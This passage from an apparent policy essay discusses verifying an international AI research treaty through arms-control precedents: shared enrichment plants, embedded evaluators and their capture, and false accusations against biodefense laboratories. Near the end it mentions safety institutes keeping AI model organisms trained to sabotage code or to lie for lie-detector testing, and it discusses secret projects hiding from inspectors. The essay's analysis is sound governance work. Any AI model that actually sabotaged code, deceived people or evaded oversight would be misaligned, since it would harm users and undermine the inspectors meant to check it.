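An AI version of the ISTC could pay researchers who lost their jobs in a halt to work on safety with foreign colleagues. A much smaller program might be enough. *Article IX* cites a 2025 interview in which David Luan, then head of an Amazon AI laboratory, estimated that he would trust fewer than 150 people with the computing budget for a leading model. Scher thinks the relevant group is larger, perhaps tens of thousands. Like the ISTC, the program would be better at keeping people away from secret projects than at detecting those projects.

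### Shared facilities

Uranium enrichment has the same problem as exempt AI research, because the same machines make both the permitted product and the forbidden one. Enrichment plants raise the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, from 0.7% to 3–5% for most power reactors. More passes through the machines raise the share to about 90%, which is enough for a bomb.

In 1970 Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands agreed to develop enrichment centrifuges together. Their company, Urenco, built plants in all three countries, supervised by a joint committee of the governments. A partner that wanted to make bomb material at a shared plant would have to deceive the others or win them over. International inspectors also visit the plants. By contrast, France kept the technology to itself at Eurodif, a company it founded with several European partners and that Iran later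 joined. The partners put in money and received rights to fuel.

Several people have proposed international AI laboratories, including Bilge's Joint AI Safety Laboratory and Miotti and Wasil's consortium. In *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), Lewis Ho and colleagues suggested a less restrictive "AI Safety Project", which would give safety researchers from many countries large amounts of compute and access to companies' models. Ho and colleagues worried that the project might draw researchers away from the companies, where their work could have more influence, and that companies would refuse to share models for security reasons.

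A treaty could require only the riskiest exempt work to happen at a shared site. The hypothetical company that wants to train six large models, for example, would have to bring its code to the shared computers. Staff from other countries could see how many models it trained, what experiments it ran and whether it deleted the models afterwards. If the computers could not start a large run without approval from two governments, either government could prevent it. Of the arrangements discussed here, this would give outsiders the most power, but it would also let one government block good research out of spite.

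The enrichment arrangement fits AI imperfectly because Eurodif's partners could take away fuel without learning how to enrich uranium, whereas researchers come to a safety laboratory to learn. A shared laboratory could let visiting teams run experiments on a model without seeing its weights or training code, but this restriction would rule out some of the most useful interpretability research.

### Leaks to a rival

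Scher and colleagues concede that verifying their agreement could leak sensitive information. Redacting a report does not solve this, because the evaluator has already read the redacted material. Anthropic heavily redacted a report by Americans it trusts, and would be far more worried about an evaluator whose government runs a competing program.

Evaluators' own computers are another target. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole a key to public AI models in March 2026 and tried but failed to reach its internal data in May. METR believes that no sensitive information got out but considers both incidents near-misses. It now holds secrets from the competitors Anthropic and OpenAI. To limit the damage from a leak, METR shares information about unreleased models only with the researchers directly involved, who refer to the models by codenames.

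A treaty could keep all the evidence on the host's premises, as OpenAI does by giving Transluce's staff devices to use on site. Rival governments could also start by sharing less sensitive information, such as how much compute each project uses. These measures would limit leaks, but an evaluator who understands a new training method could still describe it from memory back home.

### Skills that leave with the staff

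The best-known failure of this kind happened in the Urenco project. A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked for one of its Dutch subcontractors from 1972 to 1975 and took centrifuge designs back to Pakistan. Pakistan used them to enrich uranium for its bombs, and Khan's network later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Joint ownership had prevented the partner governments from misusing the plants, but it did not stop an employee from taking the designs.

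AI researchers would be even harder to contain, since they would need chips but no special factory. A joint laboratory could reduce the danger by limiting work such as weapons-related elicitation to small teams and letting everyone else study model organisms that would be useless to a criminal. *Article IX* goes further and would allow monitoring of the jobs and whereabouts of people who used to do restricted research. This would heavily burden scientists who had broken no rule, and it might deter good people from safety work. The ISTC's gentler approach is to offer such scientists decent jobs.

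### Evaluators who side with their hosts

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not one, because it has too few staff, has no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke, and is too close to the company socially. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it shares a research center with some of them. Commercial ties can also be a problem. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

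METR's criticism of the August report is some evidence against capture, since an evaluator who only wanted to please Anthropic would not have objected to the wording. But the evaluators also endorsed the company's main conclusion about risk, and one criticism cannot show how they would behave if a bad verdict threatened to shut down their host. At Davis-Besse, even government officials with no financial interest in the plant gave weight to its owner's costs.

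Anthropic says evaluators should not hold its shares or depend on it financially. Public funding, fixed terms and a rule that the host cannot choose individual evaluators would add some protection. An international team would have another safeguard, because American and Chinese evaluators would be unlikely to become loyal to the same laboratory. They would be more likely to exaggerate each other's faults.

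Evaluators can also resist loyalty more easily when they have something definite to check. Cotra's *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) points out that companies don't yet make structured safety claims that someone could cleanly confirm or refute. By contrast, an evaluator can test the claim "this project trained two models and deleted both." Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) would build the whole assessment around such specific claims, but warns that embedded evaluation may achieve little if the findings don't affect real decisions.

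### A show laboratory

A government could fill a shared laboratory with foreign guests and honest safety research while a secret team did the prohibited work elsewhere. The ISTC's donors were in roughly this position: they had partners at Obolensk, but the military laboratories stayed closed. Evaluators embedded in a shared laboratory cannot search for a site they do not know about.

A resident evaluator may notice if the country's best engineers never appear at its showpiece laboratory, or stop coming, and ask where they are. Scher also suggests regular statements from at least five employees in different divisions that no prohibited research is under way, so that several people would have to sign a lie. Scher proposes anonymous reporting channels for people who know about a secret project, and asylum for whistleblowers and their families. The model for rewards is the program run by the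 US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out over $2 billion since 2010.

All these methods depend on the secret laboratory needing a fair number of people. Scher expects AI systems to do much, perhaps all, of the research by the time an agreement takes effect. A secret project might then have only a few human staff, whose absence nobody would notice.

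## Accusations against defensive laboratories

Outsiders need ways to catch a laboratory that abuses a research exemption, but an honest laboratory also needs a way to clear its name. If it lawfully keeps anthrax, or an AI model trained to deceive, an accuser can cite that as evidence of a violation. Some accusations against biological laboratories had merit, and some were honest mistakes. Governments have also spread accusations with little or no basis.

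### Clear Vision, Bacchus and Jefferson

The three secret American projects that the *New York Times* revealed in September 2001 gave critics real grounds for suspicion.

| Project | Agency | What it involved | What officials wanted to learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear Vision | Central Intelligence Agency | Copying a small Soviet germ bomb and testing it with a harmless filling | How such a bomb falls and spreads its contents |
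| Bacchus | Defense Threat Reduction Agency | Building a small production plant from parts on the open market | Whether anyone would notice |
| Jefferson | Defense Intelligence Agency | Re-creating a modified anthrax strain that Russian scientists had made | Whether the American vaccine worked against it |

Officials defended the projects as threat assessment. Much of this work was threat characterization, which means making or testing a weapon, or part of one, to learn how to defend against it.

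Bacchus is the easiest to justify, because the plant made only a harmless stand-in for anthrax and a terrorist group might try the same thing. Jefferson also had a plausible defensive purpose. According to *The Question of Offensive/Defensive Distinctions in Biological Weapons Related Research*, Russia promised in 2000 to share a sample of its strain but did not. However, the U.S. Army's own biodefense institute had earlier decided not to repeat this Soviet work because it might infringe the BWC.

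Clear Vision was the most disputed project. A State Department legal adviser objected, but the government's review approved it. Critics thought that no motive could make a copied bomb legal, since Article I has no protective exception for weapons. A defender could reply that the treaty bans only weapons "designed" for hostile use and that the CIA had designed this one for a test.

Rosenberg and several arms control groups rejected that reading in a proposed code of conduct for biodefense. They argued that "designed" cannot mean "intended", because a government under pressure in a war might use any weapon it has, whatever its reason for building it. Colonel David Huxsoll, who commanded the army's biodefense institute, had taken a similar view in 1989, when he told the Senate that the work needed to create a weapon, including work on delivery systems, was "clearly prohibited".

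The critics seem to have the better argument. The United States itself once said that the treaty forbids an item whose design shows it could have only a hostile use, and it is hard to think of another use for a germ bomb. But building one would not show that the government wanted an arsenal.

Secrecy made the projects look worse. The United States had left them out of its yearly reports to the other treaty parties, along with two chambers of 70 and 155 cubic meters for testing airborne germs, although the Australia Group's export controls start at one cubic meter. A European official complained that the projects would make it "much easier for others to claim" that their own work was legitimate biodefense. In July 2002 an Indian defense research official said that India had tested some biological and chemical agents to develop safeguards, and that "no convention stops us from doing that".

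Rosenberg thought that governments could remove most of the suspicion by declaring such projects and admitting international inspectors, while keeping sensitive results secret. Some threats can also be assessed without a weapon. Scientists at Los Alamos simulated smallpox attacks on a computer model of a city. *United States biodefense, international law and the problem of intent* credits this work with focusing a debate about whom to vaccinate.

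### A mistaken charge against German scientists

In June 2001 a campaign group called the Sunshine Project claimed that the German armed forces' medical laboratories had crossed from defensive into offensive work. One of its examples was a strain of the bacterium that causes tularemia, an infection people can catch from rabbits and ticks. The strain carried an antibiotic resistance gene, which a weapons maker might want because it could make victims harder to treat.

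Leitenberg explains that the strain came from a Swedish defense laboratory and already contained resistance genes when the Germans received it. Biologists often use such genes as markers. They add an antibiotic to a dish, and only the bacteria that have taken up the new DNA survive. Doctors also prefer to treat tularemia with drugs other than those the strain resisted. The Sunshine Project later conceded that an aggressive intention "can surely be excluded", but it still wanted the bacteria destroyed.

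### The AIDS story

The Soviet Union deliberately spread the false claim that American scientists had created the AIDS virus. In July 1983 *Patriot*, a pro-Soviet newspaper in India, printed an anonymous letter saying they had made it at Fort Detrick in Maryland. The army had developed biological weapons there until 1969 and still did defensive research at the site, which made the claim more believable. In October 1985 the Soviet weekly *Literaturnaya Gazeta* repeated the story, citing *Patriot* as its source. Jakob Segal, a retired East German biophysicist, then supplied a scientific-sounding theory that the Americans had spliced two existing viruses together. By 1987 the story had appeared in more than 80 countries.

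Geneticists have since traced HIV to chimpanzees and dated its spread among people to the early twentieth century, long before anyone could splice genes. A newspaper reader in 1986 could not have known this, and the scientists at Fort Detrick could not easily have proved that they had never made the virus. At the time, the Soviet Union was running a secret biological weapons program through Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organization.

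The Soviet government backed away from the story after the United States declined to cooperate with Soviet scientists on AIDS while the campaign continued. Leading Soviet scientists publicly disowned the claim in late 1987, and Yevgeny Primakov, the head of Russia's foreign intelligence service, acknowledged the KGB's role in 1992.

The belief that HIV was man-made outlasted the Soviet propaganda campaign. In an American survey published in 2005, nearly half of the African Americans questioned shared this belief. The Tuskegee study, in which American government doctors left black men with syphilis untreated for decades, also contributed to it by giving people a good reason to distrust official denials.

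### The Lugar Center

After the Cold War, the United States paid for laboratories in several former Soviet republics, partly to secure the dangerous germs that Soviet institutes had left behind. Georgia's public health agency uses one of these laboratories, the Lugar Center in Tbilisi, to diagnose infections and track outbreaks.

In September 2018 Igor Giorgadze, a former Georgian security minister living in Russia, released documents that he said pointed to deadly experiments on people. The next month a Russian general, Igor Kirillov, said that 73 people had died and suggested that the Americans had tested a lethal substance on them under the guise of treatment. The documents came from a national program that gave a new drug to people with hepatitis C. The program first treated patients with severe liver disease, so some deaths were to be expected.

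That November, Georgia invited experts from more than a dozen countries to visit the center. They toured the site over two days, examined documents and interviewed staff. They found the center open about its work and saw nothing unusual for a public health laboratory. Russia did not take part, and continued to demand access for its own specialists.

### The evidence about Ukraine

Russia made similar charges about laboratories in Ukraine and used them to help justify its invasion in February 2022. Much of Russia's evidence was real but did not show weapons work.

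The U.S. Defense Department and Ukraine's health ministry signed an agreement in 2005. A working paper for the BWC Formal Consultative Meeting (2022) quoted its provisions for "cooperative biological research" and for work on detecting "biological threat agents". The United States replied that the agreement was meant to keep germs and expertise away from people who might make weapons. The Arms Control Association notes that Article X of the Biological Weapons Convention encourages such cooperation.

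The Russian Foreign Ministry's *On the sanitary and epidemiological situation in Ukraine* (2022) made a better argument. It proposed judging the laboratories' work against Ukraine's actual public health situation, which is a fair test and resembles the design test in the whaling case. But anthrax and tularemia occur naturally in Ukraine, so Ukrainian scientists had reason to study them even if other diseases killed more people.

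Russian officials also objected to research on how migratory birds carry disease, although many countries do such research to watch for bird flu. When Ukraine's health ministry ordered dangerous germs destroyed as the invasion began, the officials suspected it of destroying evidence. The World Health Organization said it had advised Ukraine to destroy such germs so that they could not escape during the fighting.

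Nothing Russia has published shows a biological weapon, a military stockpile or a plant for making either. Russia also gathered some of its material in laboratories it had occupied, without independent observers to confirm what its soldiers found.

### Articles V and VI in use

Article V of the BWC requires the parties to consult one another about problems, and they have agreed that any of them may call a formal meeting. Cuba called the first in 1997, when it accused the United States of spreading a crop pest over the island, but the meeting did not resolve the accusation. Russia called the second in June 2022, and it took place in Geneva that August and September.

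*Conclusion of Article V Formal Consultative Meeting under the Biological Weapons Convention* (Price, 2022) reports that delegations from 89 countries heard the American and Ukrainian replies. Eight states gave Russia limited support and more than five times as many rejected its claims, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russia's alleged bioweapons claims have few supporters*. That would leave somewhat fewer than 40 delegations that took neither side.

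The meeting's report recorded no consensus, which was almost inevitable because both the accuser and the accused had to agree to the outcome. Arms Control Law's *Russia's apoplexy over biological research* (2022) calls this requirement a fundamental flaw and suggests deciding by a large majority vote instead. A vote would at least produce an answer, but it would only show what governments believe a laboratory has done.

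Article VI of the Biological Weapons Convention lets a party complain to the UN Security Council. Russia became the first to use it on October 24, 2022, with a letter and attachments totaling 309 pages. It also submitted a draft resolution to set up a commission of all the Council's members to investigate the complaint and report by November 30. The commission would have included Russia and the United States but not Ukraine.

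The United Nations' *Security Council Rejects Text to Investigate Complaint* reports that only Russia and China voted for the draft on November 2. The United States, Britain and France voted against it, and the ten elected members abstained, leaving it seven votes short of the nine it needed.

According to Arms Control Law, several of the ten members that abstained were worried that the convention has no rules for an investigation, and suggested giving the commission a precise mandate. Russia reportedly ignored the suggestion. Some members said that a government that has already failed to convince an Article V meeting should bring substantial new evidence. China argued that Ukraine and the United States had not fully answered Russia's questions and that a fair investigation could help.

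UN disarmament officials repeatedly told the Council that they knew of no biological weapons program in Ukraine. Russia replied that the officials relied on Ukraine's own declarations and could not check them. This criticism was fair, but it was not evidence of a weapons program. Neither procedure produced a finding for or against Ukraine.

### The American release of June 2026

Russia's claims gained support on June 12, 2026, when Tulsi Gabbard, then the American director of national intelligence, announced evidence that the US government had funded more than 120 biological laboratories in over 30 countries, including Ukraine. ODNI's *DNI Gabbard Reveals Evidence of U.S. Taxpayer-Funded Global Biolab Program* (2026) accuses "powerful people" of covering this up and says that some of the laboratories did dangerous research with little oversight. It does not say that any of them made weapons.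 It warns that a laboratory in Ukraine probably held dangerous germs that a Russian attack could release.

Gabbard's supporters saw legitimate questions about the laboratories' work, according to *Gabbard says declassified biolab records validate concerns previously dismissed as misinformation* (Macias, 2026). But the funding was already public, since the Defense Department had said in June 2022 that it had supported 46 Ukrainian laboratories and health facilities over two decades.

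The Pandora Report (2026), a biodefense newsletter, describes the new evidence as four slides, including a draft memo and a badly inaccurate map. It says two of the slides came directly from a Russian briefing. If so, Russia was soon citing its own material as official American evidence.

Radio Svoboda reported that Ukraine's foreign ministry responded to Gabbard's release by saying the country had never worked on biological weapons. A week after the release, Russia's Defense Ministry called the documents further evidence that Ukraine had broken the convention. Xinhua's *Russia says declassified U.S. documents support claims over Ukrainian biolabs* (2026) reports that a Russian general pointed to the map, which showed laboratories studying plague, anthrax and Ebola. The Russian news site Life.ru reported that in October a Russian diplomat cited Gabbard at the United Nations and said work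 on "components" of biological weapons might still be under way in Ukraine. Gabbard's release gave Russia a more credible source to quote but no new evidence of weapons.

### Whom openness persuaded

The 2018 visit to Tbilisi persuaded the experts who took part and gave other governments a first-hand account to cite, but Russia was not persuaded. The visit was good evidence against the specific claim that the center was a disguised weapons laboratory. However, a two-day visit arranged by the host could not rule out secret work at another site or in another year, as the visits to Biopreparat had shown.

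The visit Georgia hosted was a form of peer review, in which a government invites foreign specialists to examine and comment on its biological work. France had tried the idea in 2013, and Germany opened a military medical laboratory in Munich to foreign experts in 2016. Such visits are probably most useful before anyone makes an accusation, because afterward a sympathetic report from invited guests looks like part of the government's defense.

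Published lists of projects let independent scientists check whether a suspicious-sounding project has an ordinary purpose, but they also give accusers authentic material to quote out of context, as Russia did with the 2005 agreement. The 2022 figure for Ukraine did not stop an American official from announcing four years later that the laboratories had been hidden.

Whether more information settles an accusation depends mainly on what the audience wants. The Sunshine Project changed its mind about German intentions when it learned more about the bacteria, and undecided governments may do the same. But a government that gains from an accusation has no reason to accept the answer. France, Britain and the United States told the Security Council that Russia would reject any finding it disliked. They may be right, but a guilty government could use the same argument to avoid ever submitting to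 an investigation.

### What an accuser gains

An accuser can often succeed by raising doubt, without winning the argument. In Geneva, for example, some delegations neither endorsed Russia's claims nor defended Ukraine.

Accusations also put pressure on countries that host foreign-funded laboratories. During riots in Almaty in January 2022, Kazakhstan's health ministry had to deny rumors that an American-funded laboratory there had been seized. A small country may decide that disease research is not worth a quarrel with a powerful neighbor. During the Security Council debate, several African, Asian and Latin American countries worried that unproven charges would discredit peaceful cooperation in biology.

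An accusation can draw attention away from the accuser's own laboratories, as the AIDS story did. The Pandora Report notes that Russia is building a new high-security laboratory at a military virology site where researchers have worked with Ebola and smallpox. High-security laboratories also have defensive uses, so the construction does not prove that Russia has a weapons program. But Russia asks other governments to accept a defensive explanation for its own site while rejecting the same explanation for Ukraine's laboratories.

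A government risks little by making a false charge. Russia lost a vote in New York, but the convention has no penalty for a reckless complaint. The AIDS campaign ended differently because the United States withheld something Soviet scientists wanted. Arms Control Law suggests a milder deterrent, a rule that a government may not base an Article VI complaint on evidence that an earlier meeting found insufficient. Any penalty would have to be small, though, or a country with an honest suspicion might keep quiet. Before Pasechnik defected, for example, Western governments could not have proved their suspicions about Biopreparat.

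### How AI evaluators could face the same charge

The following example is hypothetical and inferred from biology. Suppose the United States funded an AI evaluation institute in Kazakhstan. The institute keeps a model organism, an AI model trained to sabotage computer code, and a set of graded questions about biological weapons. A Russian official could then say that an American-funded laboratory near the border was training AI to commit sabotage and testing machines on germ warfare. The statement would be true, but most listeners would not know that such work is a normal part of safety research.

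An inexperienced inspector could also make the Sunshine Project's mistake. Training code that rewards a model for lying looks damning unless the inspector knows that another researcher needs the lies to test a lie detector.

Deleting hazardous models could cause the same trouble as Ukraine's order to destroy its germs. An institute that wiped a dangerous model when war threatened would be acting responsibly, but it would also destroy the best evidence of what the model was. It could leave a sealed copy with a neutral government, but the hazard would then still exist. It could more safely record a cryptographic fingerprint of each model, a short code computed from the model's file that changes if the file does. If an accuser later produced a different model and claimed it was the declared one, the fingerprints would not match, though this would not prove that the institute had never possessed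 an undeclared model.

Treaty procedures would matter more than these technical measures. An AI agreement could settle in advance who investigates a complaint, how quickly they must arrive and what they may see, so the parties don't have to negotiate these rules during a dispute. It could also let an accused institute request an investigation, a right Cuba did not have when it was accused in 2002. Investigators should be able to report their findings even if the accuser or the accused objects, and to say plainly when they found nothing to support the charge.
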